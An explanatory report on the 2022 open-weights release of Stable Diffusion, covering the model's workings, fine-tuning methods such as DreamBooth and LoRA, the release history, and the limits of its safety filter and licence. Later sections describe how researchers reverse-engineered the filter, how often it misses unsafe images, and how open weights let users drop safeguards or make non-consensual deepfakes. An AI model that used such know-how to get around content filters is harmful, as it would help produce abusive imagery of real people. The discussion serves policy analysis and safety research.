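# The open release of Stable Diffusion and what it implies for speech, music and video generators

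## What is Stable Diffusion, and what does releasing a model's weights mean?

Stable Diffusion is a computer model that makes pictures from written descriptions. A user types a phrase such as "a photograph of an astronaut riding a horse", and the model produces a new image to match in a few seconds. Robin Rombach of LMU Munich and Patrick Esser of the software company Runway led the work, and Stability AI, a London start-up, provided the computing power. In August 2022 they published the model so that anyone could download it. As the programmer Simon Willison (2022) wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, "they released the whole thing." OpenAI and Google kept the best-known rivals of that year, DALL-E 2 and Imagen, on their own machines.

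Most of the Stable Diffusion release was a single file of about four gigabytes containing the model's weights, which are numbers. The file mattered because of how the model works and how little hardware it needs.

### From a prompt to a picture

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, its developers add a known amount of random noise to a picture and have a neural network estimate the noise. The network ε_θ receives the noisy picture x_t and the noise level t, and training reduces the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖², the squared gap between the real noise ε and the estimate. The developers repeat this over millions of pictures and at every noise level, from faint grain to pure static. To generate a picture, the trained network starts with static, estimates the noise, removes some of it, and repeats until a picture is left.

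Earlier diffusion models did all this on pixels, which was slow. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues reported in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) that training the strongest of them took the equivalent of 150 to 1,000 days on a single data-centre chip, and that producing 50,000 images took about five days on a newer one. They pointed out that most of the data in a digital image records detail too fine for people to notice, yet the network had to process every pixel at every step. In their design, a pair of networks called an autoencoder compresses a picture into a small grid of numbers, the "latent", and expands the grid back into a picture. The diffusion model works only on the grid.

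Rombach and colleagues tested how far to compress images by shrinking each side by factors from 1 (no compression) to 32. Training was slow with little compression, and at 32 the autoencoder discarded too much information. Factors between 4 and 16 gave a good balance. After two million training steps, the version with a factor of 8 beat the uncompressed version by 38 points on FID, a standard measure of how far generated images are from real ones. In a separate task, filling in missing parts of a picture, compression made the model at least 2.7 times faster and improved its FID score. Stable Diffusion uses a factor of 8.

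Generating a picture then takes three components, which Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion with Diffusers* (2022) describes in order. (Hugging Face is the company whose site hosted the download.)

First, the text encoder turns the prompt into a table of 77 by 768 numbers, with 77 positions for words and pieces of words and 768 numbers describing each. Rombach and Esser took the encoder from CLIP, an OpenAI model that had learned to match pictures with captions, and used it without training it further.

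The program next fills a 64 by 64 by 4 grid with random numbers, and a denoising network called a U-Net estimates the noise in the grid. A fixed formula, the scheduler, uses the estimate to compute a slightly cleaner grid. These two steps repeat about 50 times. The prompt influences the grid through "cross-attention". At several layers of the network, each location in the grid gets a relevance score for each of the 77 text positions and takes in information from those positions in proportion to the scores.

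At each step, the program makes two noise estimates, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt. It multiplies the difference between them, by 7.5 by default, and adds the result to the empty-prompt estimate. If the estimate for some number in the grid is 0.20 without the prompt and 0.24 with it, the program uses 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.04 = 0.50. A higher multiplier makes pictures match the prompt more closely but also makes them somewhat less varied.

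Finally, the decoder half of the autoencoder expands the clean grid into a 512 by 512 pixel image in a single pass. No step needs a connection to the developer, and with the same software and settings, the same starting noise gives the same picture every time.

The model's images in 2022 had obvious faults. The *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, written by Rombach and Esser for their research group, CompVis, warned that the model could not produce legible text or perfect photorealism and might get faces wrong.

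### Why it ran on a home computer

A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), so it has 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 values. Its latent has 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 values, 48 times fewer. With two noise estimates in each of 50 steps, the denoising network processes this smaller grid about a hundred times per picture, saving computation each time.

The model is also small. The copy of the developers' README on Hugging Face gives 860 million learned numbers for the denoising network and 123 million for the text encoder. The download page, CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v-1-4-original*, lists a 4.27-gigabyte weights file. At four bytes per number, the file holds about 1.07 billion numbers. The denoising network and text encoder account for all but about 85 million of these, most of which belong to the autoencoder.

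A graphics card has to hold the model's weights in its own memory, along with the intermediate results of the calculation. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* put the total at 6.9 gigabytes, while the README from the same month specified a card with at least 10. Part of the difference probably comes from numerical precision. Storing each weight in two bytes instead of four halves the space the model takes up, and Hugging Face recommended doing so on smaller cards. Either way, cards sold for video games could meet the requirement. Before the release, PC Gamer's *Upcoming AI image generator will run on an RTX 3080* had reported that the model would run on that gaming card, which had been on sale since 2020.

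CompVis reported that training the model took 150,000 hours of computing on A100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips, with 256 of them working in parallel. A single chip would have needed about 17 years. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the result of that training and pays only for the electricity to run the model.

### Weights, open weights and open source

The numbers in the file are the model's weights. A neural network consists of a design, which takes a modest amount of code to write down, and a very large set of weights, which training adjusts little by little until the outputs come out right. The design produces only noise without the trained weights. Anyone who has both can run the model, and anyone who can run it on their own machine can also change the weights.

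Stability AI's statement that its file "compresses the visual information of humanity into a few gigabytes" is mostly misleading if taken to mean that the file stores pictures. Willison put the last and most selective training set at roughly 600 million images, which would leave about seven bytes of weights for each, far too few to store a picture. That is only an average, though, and CompVis did observe some memorisation of images that were repeated in the data.

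A model has *open weights* when anyone can download these numbers, even if the developer withholds everything else and the licence restricts their use. *Open source* is a stricter label. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, extended that definition to AI in 2024. An AI system qualifies only if people may use, study, modify and share it for any purpose, and if the developer publishes the weights, the full code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

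In the *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, Stability AI's chief executive called the model open source. It did not meet the Open Source Initiative's later definition, because its licence prohibited certain uses, such as giving medical advice and generating false information. The release still included far more than the weights alone: code, four successive versions from the training run, and an account of the data. Some critics want a stricter definition. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier objected that the Initiative's definition lets developers keep training data secret, even though the data is in effect a neural network's source code.

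That argument matters a good deal to anyone who wants to audit or rebuild a model, but it has little bearing on who controls a model's use, because the weights are enough to run it.

### What a developer gives up

The alternative to a download is a hosted model, which stays on the developer's servers. Users send prompts through a website or a programming interface and get pictures back. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) distinguishes the two by who has control. Everything a user does with a hosted model passes through the developer, while users can run and modify a downloaded model without the developer's oversight. In practice, the developer of a hosted model has five powers that it would lose if users could download the model.

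| Power over a hosted model | After the weights are on someone else's disk |
|---|---|
| Block: refuse a prompt or hold back an image | The user decides whether any filter runs |
| Log: keep a record of prompts and pictures | The developer receives no record |
| Suspend: close an abuser's account | No account exists |
| Patch: replace the model for every user at once | Old copies go on working as before |
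| Withdraw: switch the model off | Copies remain, and people can pass them on |

A developer can still publish a better version, ask websites to remove the old one, or take a user to court for breaching the licence, but none of this changes the copies people already have. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* says that nobody can contain an open-weight model after release, and that others can train it further to get around its built-in safeguards. This remains the common view in 2026. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, that year's International AI Safety Report found that misuse is harder to prevent and to trace when a model's weights are open.

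A company that hosts a model may use these five powers badly or hardly at all. A model can also be hosted and downloadable at the same time. Stability AI ran a website called DreamStudio, where it could block and log requests and suspend accounts, while the same model ran outside its control on other people's computers. Many users were drawn to running the model themselves because their prompts stayed private and no company could change or discontinue a tool they had built their work around.

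### Changing the model: fine-tuning, DreamBooth and LoRA

Anyone who has the weights can run the model and also *fine-tune* it, which means training it a little further on a smaller set of examples. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, somebody who wants better pictures of livestock can continue the training on photographs of cows. The model keeps most of its general ability and improves at the chosen subject. This takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in the original training, because the model can already produce plausible animals, grass and daylight.

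*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022), published in the same month as Stable Diffusion's public release, showed how to teach a model one particular thing, such as the user's own dog, from three to five photographs. The method pairs each photograph with a phrase like "a [V] dog", where [V] stands for a rare string of characters with almost no prior meaning to the model. After training, the prompt "a [V] dog in the Acropolis" produces an image of that dog there.

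After training on so few pictures, the model starts to draw this particular dog when asked for any dog, and it tends to repeat the poses in the photographs. The remedy is to add about a thousand pictures of ordinary dogs, generated by the original model, to the training data, so that the word "dog" keeps its general meaning. About 1,000 training steps are enough, which took five minutes on one A100.

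Ruiz and colleagues compared DreamBooth with Textual Inversion, which leaves the network's weights unchanged and learns a new "word" for the subject. Human judges preferred DreamBooth's likeness 68% of the time and Textual Inversion's 22%, with the rest undecided. The tests covered 30 objects and pets, so they do not show how well DreamBooth works for other subjects, but they suggest that changing the weights achieves something that a well-chosen prompt cannot. Much of the development took place on Imagen, whose weights only Google had, but anybody could try the method with Stable Diffusion.

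DreamBooth adjusts every layer of the network, so each new subject means another file of several gigabytes, and the training needs a powerful card. *Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, removed most of that burden. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised it at Microsoft for language models. A network stores its weights in large rectangular grids, or matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every entry in a grid W. LoRA leaves W frozen and learns a correction to add to it, and the correction has to be the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

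new weights = W + BA

The simplest case is a multiplication table. Let B be the column 1, 2, 0, −1 and A the row 3, 0, 1, 2. Their product fills a grid of four by four:

| B × A | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **2** | 6 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **−1** | −3 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

Eight numbers determine all sixteen entries. Such a grid has rank 1, and adding up four multiplication tables gives a grid of rank 4 at most. The reduction grows with the size of the grid. A grid of 768 by 768 has 589,824 entries, but a rank-4 correction to it takes only 2 × 4 × 768 = 6,144 numbers, 96 times fewer. The correction cannot take every form, but Hu and colleagues guessed that the changes a model needs for a new task are simple enough for this not to matter much. On their language tests, LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly better.

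LoRA reduces the memory needed for training as well as the size of the file. Ordinary training keeps extra numbers in memory for each weight, including the latest correction and, with the most common method, running averages of earlier ones. Frozen weights need none of these. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, LoRA cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file stored for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Users can add LoRA's correction to the original weights before running the model, so it doesn't slow the model down, and can subtract it later.

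Independent programmers, starting with Simo Ryu, adapted the method to Stable Diffusion, according to Synced's *Hugging Face Releases LoRA Scripts for Efficient Stable Diffusion Fine-Tuning* (2023). It also works with DreamBooth. The example add-on in Hugging Face's *LoRA Support in Diffusers* is 3 megabytes, about 1/1,400 the size of the full model, and can be trained on gaming cards or on the free tiers of online computing services. Later add-ons can reach a few hundred megabytes. An add-on of any size does nothing by itself, since it holds only corrections to one particular set of weights. People can trade these small files freely because everyone can get the same base model.

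## What was released in August 2022, and why?

The base model that those add-ons modify became public over twelve days in August 2022. Stability AI first let people use the model through a test on Discord, a group-chat service, without giving them its weights. By the time of the company's launch announcement, more than 10,000 testers were making 1.7 million images a day. On 10 August it began giving the weights to researchers only, about 1,000 of them according to the AI news site ActuIA. The company promised a public release "soon".

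### The leak and the public release

The restricted stage lasted about a week. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, someone leaked the model on the anonymous message board 4chan before its release date, and users there made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities with it. The database, which relies on a single press report, dates the incident to 17 August. A trade press article published on 18 August, ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022), described a controversy over the model's ability to draw public figures and other subjects that OpenAI's filters blocked.

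On 22 August Stability AI announced the public release. The recommended weights, version 1.4, had only slightly more training than version 1.3, which researchers had already received. They came with a safety filter that users could adjust and a licence that prohibited some uses. Stability AI's website DreamStudio had opened to the public a day earlier.

The leak probably made little difference, because Stability AI had intended to publish the weights anyway. But it did defeat the purpose of the restricted stage. Every approved researcher received a complete copy of the model, so a single leaked copy was enough to give other people access.

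Stable Diffusion went from testers to researchers to the public, which looked like the staged release that OpenAI had made well known with its language model GPT-2. OpenAI was worried that people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce false or abusive text, so it published a small version in February 2019, then larger ones, and the full model in November. OpenAI had months to look for misuse before each new step. Stability AI left twelve days between its two steps, and the leaked model was already circulating for several of them.

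### Who made it, and who released it

Six organisations had a part in the release.

| Organisation | Contribution |
|---|---|
| CompVis, which had moved from Heidelberg to LMU Munich | The research on latent diffusion; Rombach, who led the project with Esser; the download page |
| Runway | Esser |
| Stability AI | Computing, research by its own team, DreamStudio, the public announcements |
| LAION, a German non-profit | The training data |
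| EleutherAI, a research collective known for open language models | Support from its community |
| Hugging Face | Hosting; help with the licence and the safety filter |

Besides lending chips, Stability AI had supported the creation of LAION-5B, the dataset that supplied the training pictures, according to The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website* (2022). Early testers rated pictures for beauty, and a program built on those ratings selected the most attractive part of the dataset for training. The company had a cluster of 4,000 A100 chips, far more than were used to train this model.

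When it announced new funding in October 2022, Stability AI (2022) called itself "the company behind Stable Diffusion". But *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), its March 2024 response to a US government consultation on open weights, attributes the release of version 1.0 to the Munich group and of version 1.5 to Runway. The same footnote says that Stability AI took over exclusive development only with version 2.0, in late 2022.

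Each description is partly right. CompVis published the files on its own page, but Stability AI announced the release in its own name and wrote that "we" had put the licence and the filter in place. The press and investors also turned to Stability AI.

Who developed and released the model matters because a person harmed by it, or a photographer whose work was used to train it, has to decide whom to hold responsible. The AI Incident Database lists Stability AI, Runway, LAION, EleutherAI and CompVis as alleged developers, and Stability AI alone as the deployer. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, the trial was partly about who had brought the model to British users. Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, summarises the issue as whether importing and distributing the model in the UK infringed Getty's copyright, a claim that the court rejected. Casper, Christoffersen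 and Yew, in *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*, complain more broadly that responsibility becomes more diffuse as more parties pass a model along.

### DALL-E 2 and its controls

OpenAI had announced DALL-E 2 in April 2022 as a hosted model. *OpenAI developed DALLE-2* lists ten precautions, covering every stage from the training data to the finished picture. OpenAI filtered the data, tested the model internally and had outsiders test it, and did not release the weights or the details of the network's design. Users had to register with an email address, explain why they wanted access, and wait. Filters checked their prompts and the resulting images. OpenAI suspended people who kept trying forbidden prompts, and it kept updating the system as problems came up.

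Some of these precautions had side effects, and OpenAI relaxed others. *AI-generated images, like DALL-E, spark rival brands and controversy* (Tiku, Washington Post, 2022) reported that removing graphic sexual and violent pictures from the data also made the model produce fewer images of women, so OpenAI had to rebalance the results. About 25 outside researchers tested the model from February and recommended against letting it generate photorealistic faces or accept uploads of them. OpenAI kept the feature, saying it could not learn to handle faces safely without it, but told early users not to post such faces on social media. It dropped that rule in June, and in September it let users upload and edit pictures of real faces.

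DALL-E 2's filters seem to have been stricter about sex than about public figures and politics, although the evidence is anecdotes and a reporter's trials rather than a systematic test. Casper and colleagues knew of no clear case in which anyone had got particularly offensive content out of the model, and they cited Reddit users who had tried to make pornography, failed, and often lost their accounts. Tiku had more success with other forbidden subjects. She uploaded and edited well-known photographs of Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, and she got realistic pictures of protesters breaking down the gates of the White House.

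Hosting the model also let OpenAI admit users gradually. It started with 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users in April (OpenAI, 2022) and began adding up to 1,000 people a week in May (OpenAI, *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, 2022). On 20 July it started to invite a million people from the waiting list and to charge for extra use (OpenAI, *DALL·E now available in beta*, 2022). It abolished the waiting list on 28 September. By then DALL-E 2 had more than 1.5 million users, none of whom had a copy of the weights.

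That last step came five weeks after the public release of Stable Diffusion. Competition may well have made OpenAI move faster, but the evidence is circumstantial. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) attributes the decision to improvements in its filters and misuse detection from months of real-world use. VentureBeat placed the decision in the context of more accessible competitors, naming Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, a hosted generator that had opened to the public in July. Tiku wrote that such upstarts had eroded OpenAI's ability to lead by example. Neither article quotes anyone at OpenAI saying that competition determined the timing. OpenAI had also invited its million users before Stability AI announced anything, so it was already moving toward general access.

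In September 2022, OpenAI published the weights of Whisper, a speech-recognition model. Latent Space's *How Open Source is eating AI* suggests, only as speculation, that the reception of Stable Diffusion influenced that decision.

Google was more cautious than OpenAI. It withheld its generators Imagen and Parti without even a public demonstration, citing concerns about bias, harassment and misinformation. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which ranks release methods from fully closed to fully open, found that large companies tended to keep their powerful systems closed, and that the organisations that opened theirs had mostly made openness a founding principle. All three companies fit this pattern.

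### The case for openness, in Mostaque's words

Emad Mostaque, a former hedge fund manager, founded Stability AI and ran it until he resigned in March 2024. He gave several reasons for publishing the weights, and the one he repeated most was about control. He told the columnist Parmy Olson, in the Taipei Times (2022), that "self-appointed people in Palo Alto" should not decide who could use such models. In an interview with Smith (2023), in *OpenAI’s actions 'fundamentally wrong', says Stability AI’s Emad Mostaque*, he gave the example of Ukraine, which OpenAI did not serve. If OpenAI had been the only provider of image models, he argued, a country at war would have had no access to them. OpenAI replied that conditions in some countries made it difficult or impossible to offer its tools there.

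A second reason was creativity. PetaPixel's *Open Source AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Released to the Public* (2022) quoted Mostaque introducing the model on launch day as the first of a series meant to "activate the creative potential of humanity". Stability AI was not alone in this aim. An OpenAI researcher had told Fortune (2022) in April that he hoped tools like DALL-E 2 would "democratize" people's ability to create what they wanted. Mostaque and the investor who wrote to him in August used the same verb. Olson objected that democracy depends on governance, and she saw little of it in the release. Mostaque could, however, point to a community of several thousand developers and supporters who had discussed on Discord when the release would be safe.

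He expected 99 per cent of users to have good intentions and argued that fakes were coming anyway. He called his rivals' restrictions "paternalistic" and said that the hundreds of thousands of developers working on the model would also build countermeasures against misuse. Yet his company restricted sexual and violent prompts on DreamStudio, as The Decoder noted, and left such limits to the user in the downloadable model.

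The main dispute is whether fakes were coming anyway, because if they were, the release added little harm. Olson was uneasy about the release but agreed that someone else would have done it if Stability AI had not. Casper and colleagues also thought that generators of offensive images were probably inevitable, but "not this soon". They thought a delay was worth having because it would give lawmakers and safety researchers time to catch up. They also blamed OpenAI for proving that such a model was possible and publishing much of the method, which made copies easier to fund and build. Less than five months after DALL-E 2 appeared, anyone could download a comparable model. Nobody knows how much longer that would have taken without Stability AI, but even a year's delay would have mattered to the people whom the first users targeted.

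### A business built on a free model

The company also expected to make money. It would keep the basic model free and charge for running it through DreamStudio and a programming interface for businesses. Mostaque told Olson that it would also sell licences to generate famous characters. He told Smith that a free core with paid services was "a really good, tried and tested business model".

DreamStudio gave users 200 free credits, then charged £1 ($1.18 at the time) for 100 images, or about 1.2 cents each. OpenAI charged $15 for 115 credits, which Creative Bloq (2022) estimated was enough for 460 images, or about 3.3 cents each. DreamStudio's low prices helped attract users, but anyone with a suitable graphics card could run the model themselves without paying, and other companies were free to host it too.

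Casper and colleagues accused both OpenAI and Stability AI of claiming to be blameless while profiting greatly from their models. Stability AI's fundraising history gives that charge some support. Mathews and Garfinkle (2024) reconstructed this history in *Inside the $1 billion love affair between Stability AI’s ‘complicated’ founder*, using company documents and interviews with 20 investors, former employees and others. Before the release, the company was valued at about $100 million and had a backlog of unpaid bills for Amazon's computing services. One former employee described the company as "very hand-to-mouth".

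About ten days after the test version appeared in early August, the investment firm Coatue emailed Mostaque, praising the potential of such models to "democratize" creative work and expressing surprise that so few of their developers were truly open. In his presentation to investors at the time, Mostaque described Stability AI as the "only competitor" to image models like DALL-E 2. Within another ten days, he told an associate that he had an offer. When the deal closed on 19 September, Coatue, the venture firm Lightspeed and others invested $101 million at a valuation of $1 billion. Stability AI announced the deal on 17 October and said 200,000 developers had downloaded the model.

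Openness was clearly a large part of what attracted the investors, but Stability AI did not necessarily publish the weights to please them. Coatue's email probably arrived after the company had already promised a public release, and Mostaque had said from the start that he aimed to support open research. Both motives also favored release. A small company could not outspend OpenAI or Google, but it could become famous within weeks by giving away what they withheld.

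Mostaque's account of the funding may not be entirely reliable. In August he said that only the company's 75 employees had voting rights and that no big funds had control. By the autumn a Coatue partner sat on the board, although Mostaque kept a majority of the votes. He told Smith that he had done the whole round "in like six days", but Mathews and Garfinkle found that investors had more than a month to examine the company. In 2023 Forbes accused him of exaggerating his credentials and the company's partnerships, which he denied. The business plan may also have been vaguer than he made it sound. A former employee recalled that for a long time the company gave models away and looked for revenue elsewhere, and Mostaque himself said it would have been "weird" to have a defined strategy so early.

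### Six release conditions

Six conditions, including a sponsor with something to gain, seem to have made the release possible. This list is an inference from the events of 2022, because nobody involved set one out at the time.

1. A small company could afford the training. CompVis reported 150,000 chip-hours, which at an assumed rental price of $4 an hour comes to $600,000. Stability AI's comments to the US government put the cost of training OpenAI's language model GPT-4 at $100 million.
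2. A large public dataset existed. LAION had collected links to billions of captioned pictures from the web, and Stable Diffusion's training drew on 2.3 billion of them, according to *Exploring 12 Million of the 2.3 Billion Images*. OpenAI had trained DALL-E 2 on hundreds of millions of pictures that it kept private.
3. The model ran on a home graphics card of the kind sold for video games, so the weights were useful to people without access to a data centre.
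4. A sponsor gained from the release. Stability AI got users, publicity and a valuation ten times higher, and it had no older product that a free model could undercut.
5. No law or rights holder could stop it beforehand. The United States had no federal law on deepfakes, and the California and Virginia statutes that Tiku mentions dealt with distributing them. Representative Anna Eshoo's letter of protest came in September. A group of artists sued in January 2023, when the weights had been public for nearly five months.
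6. Users wanted to adapt the model. Within the first week they had built ready-to-run notebooks, a plug-in for the design program Figma and a search engine for prompts, as The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion Is the Most Important AI Art Model Ever* reported.

One release is not enough to show that all six conditions were necessary, and some could probably make up for the lack of others. For example, a richer sponsor could have paid for more expensive training or licensed a private image collection. The fourth condition has the best support because OpenAI and Google provide a comparison. Both had the money, data and technical skill in the same year and faced the same lack of law, but each had more to lose from publishing its weights than Stability AI did.

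The sixth condition differs from the others because Stability AI could have published the weights even if nobody wanted to change them. User demand explains why so many people kept copies and built on them, which made the release hard to undo. The fifth condition depends heavily on timing, since a court ruling three years later comes too late to affect the copies people already have.

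## How did the safety filter and the licence work, and why did they not bind users?

No law required safeguards when Stable Diffusion was released in August 2022, so the developers chose their own. The software package included a safety filter that checked finished pictures for sexual content, and the weights came with a licence that listed forbidden uses. Users could usually ignore either one, because the filter ran on their own machines and the licence only mattered if somebody was able and willing to enforce it.

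### How the filter judged a picture

The filter checks each picture after the model has finished it. According to *DiffGuard* (El Khader, Al Bouzidi and colleagues, 2024), the filter first passes the picture through the image half of CLIP, the OpenAI model whose text half processes the prompts. This produces an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what is in the picture. CLIP produces the same kind of embedding for phrases, so a program can measure how closely a picture matches an idea. The filter compares the picture's embedding with 17 fixed embeddings, each for an unwanted concept. If the similarity to any concept is above that concept's threshold, the user gets a black image instead.

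The measure is cosine similarity. If each embedding is an arrow, this is the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies each pair of matching numbers and adds the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two arrows. The answer is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that embeddings had only two entries, and that the concept's embedding was (3, 4) and a picture's was (4, 3). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Both embeddings have length 5, so the similarity is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96, and a filter with a threshold of 0.75 would block the picture. A picture at (4, −3) would score 0 and pass.

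Pictures with intermediate scores are hard to classify. For example, four explicit pictures might score 0.96, 0.88, 0.79 and 0.62, while four harmless ones might score 0.83 (a beach photograph), 0.70, 0.45 and 0.20.

| Threshold | Explicit pictures missed | Harmless pictures blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 0.75 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.85 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

No threshold sorts all eight pictures correctly, because the beach photograph scores higher than two of the explicit ones. Stable Diffusion's developers set a value for each concept by hand, according to the model card reproduced in DeepInfra's *Stable Diffusion v1-4*.

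The filter blocked some harmless images and missed some that it was meant to block. *Attention Shift* (2024) lists "An image of a triangle" among the harmless prompts that produced a black image.

The filter also missed many unsafe images. In *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), it flagged only 40% of the pictures that people had marked as unsafe. For *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two people labelled 400 generated images as safe or unsafe. The filter agreed with them 59.0% of the time and a hosted moderation service 89.2%, while random guessing would have agreed 50% of the time. In *UnsafeBench* (2024), the filter did worse on AI-generated pictures than on real ones, with F1 scores of 0.727 and 0.833 respectively. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms.

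The 40% figure probably makes the filter look worse than it is in everyday use. The test pictures came from people who were looking for failures, and some showed violence or harmful stereotypes, which the filter was not built to catch.

### What it covered

Rando, Paleka and colleagues reverse-engineered the filter in 2022 and reported in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* that all 17 of its concepts concerned sexual content and that it ignored violence and gore. It had no concept for propaganda or real people either, so a fake news photograph of a politician would pass. If a picture was sexual, the filter could not detect whether the person in it was real or had consented. Representative Eshoo complained in a September 2022 letter, reproduced by Vote Smart, that people could use Stable Diffusion for propaganda, violent images and disinformation that DALL-E 2 blocked.

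Users could not look any of this up, because the software contained the concepts only as lists of numbers. According to the model card, the developers hid them on purpose to make reverse-engineering harder. The page history on Hugging Face shows that this explanation was added on 30 August, eight days after the release.

Rando and colleagues thought the secrecy was a mistake. People who built services on the model could not tell what the filter left out, and outsiders could not help improve it. A small research team still worked out the list within months, so it is hard to see what the secrecy achieved.

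### A filter on the user's machine and a filter on a server

The filter's accuracy mattered less than the fact that it was separate code from the model's weights, which produced the same picture with or without it. The filter therefore worked only for people who kept it, and the licence did not require them to keep it.

The developers may never have meant the safety filter to restrain determined users. Stability AI presented it as a convenience, a way to remove pictures "that may not be desired by the model user", and said its settings could be "readily adjusted". Eshoo's letter also quotes a message in which Mostaque told testers on Discord that anyone who wanted to make offensive pictures should do so on their own graphics cards after the release. Eshoo called this giving directions for misuse. That may be unfair, since some of the pictures Mostaque had in mind would have been legal, but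 he clearly did not expect the filter to stop people making them.

The same filter would have applied to every user if it had run on a developer's server, because users of a hosted model have no access to the program that checks the pictures. DALL-E 2 worked this way. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) write in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that they know of no evidence that anyone used it on a large scale to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images of a real person made or shared without consent. Researchers later got some sexual content past its safeguards. The comparison with Stable Diffusion does not show how much the server mattered, because OpenAI had also removed sexual pictures from DALL-E 2's training data.

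Filters that run on a company's servers have drawbacks too. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, point out that a company that monitors its users may have to look at confidential material. They also found that developers have no technical safeguards for some of their own rules. For example, many forbid using their language models for professional advice, yet the models answer medical, legal and financial questions.

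### What the licence allowed and banned

The project's earlier terms allowed only research use and forbade people to pass the weights on. The code change *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License* (2022) replaced them with a far more permissive licence. RAIL stands for Responsible AI License, and the M means it covers a model. According to the RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, the developers adapted it from the licence for BLOOM, an open language model. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute welcomed such licences as a middle way, because developers worried about misuse had previously had almost no option but to keep their models closed.

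*CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022) gives everyone a free, perpetual and irrevocable right to copy, change and share the model and to run it as a service, commercially if they like. The licensors claim no rights in the pictures. Users are accountable for what they generate and must respect 11 restrictions. They may not, among other things:

- break the law
- exploit or harm minors
- defame or harass people
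- spread false information in order to harm others
- give medical advice
- predict who will commit a crime
- make fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights

The last three are odd concerns for an image generator and are probably left over from the licence for BLOOM. The list does not explicitly mention pornography, violence or pictures of real people. Henderson and Lemley read the clauses on harassment and harm as a ban on non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which seems right, but users have to infer the ban from those clauses.

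The licence requires anyone who shares the model or a fine-tuned version, or offers either as a service, to pass on a copy of the licence and include the same restrictions in their own terms. This applies even to a new model trained to imitate Stable Diffusion using images it generated.

In clause 7 of the licence, the developers reserve a right to restrict the model remotely if someone breaks the rules, and ask users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. But the downloaded model works without any connection to its developers, so they had no way to restrict it remotely.

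### Who could enforce it?

If a man downloads the weights and makes sexual pictures of a colleague, she probably has no claim under the licence, because she is not a party to it, and would need to rely on some other law. The people who could invoke the licence are the licensors (the copyright notice names Rombach, Esser and "contributors"), and they would first have to find out about the pictures. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, describe tools for detecting such breaches as "severely lacking", since there is no reliable way to trace a picture back to a model, let alone to one person's copy of it.

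To enforce the licence, the licensor would next have to identify the user who broke it. The download page on Hugging Face had a gate, which the site's staff reworded two days after the release to stress the licence. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, explain that such a gate can make people agree explicitly and leave contact details, so the contract is more likely to hold up in court than one based on a notice on a web page. The gate doesn't affect copies that people get from a friend or another site.

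The licensors would then need a legal right to enforce, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that they have one. A licence is permission to do something that the owner could otherwise forbid. For software, that power comes from copyright, which in the United States protects the work of human authors. A training program computes a model's weights, and Henderson and Lemley think courts may see them as purely functional. If copyright doesn't protect the weights, nobody needs permission to use them, and the licence's conditions can't be enforced through copyright. The licence might still be a contract, but a contract binds only those who agreed to it, and some American courts refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying what copyright law leaves free to copy.

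No court had settled this argument about American law by August 2026, as *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) confirms. The licensors might win, but the licence's wording would still not help them much, because they granted the copyright permission irrevocably and included no clause that ends it after a forbidden use.

As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model developer that had sued for damages or an injunction over such terms. They considered NCII made with Stable Diffusion a perfect test case. They did not think cost fully explained the lack of lawsuits, because large companies can afford lawyers and some lawyers would take the work for free. In 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney, rather than any developer, sued operators of websites that used open models for NCII.

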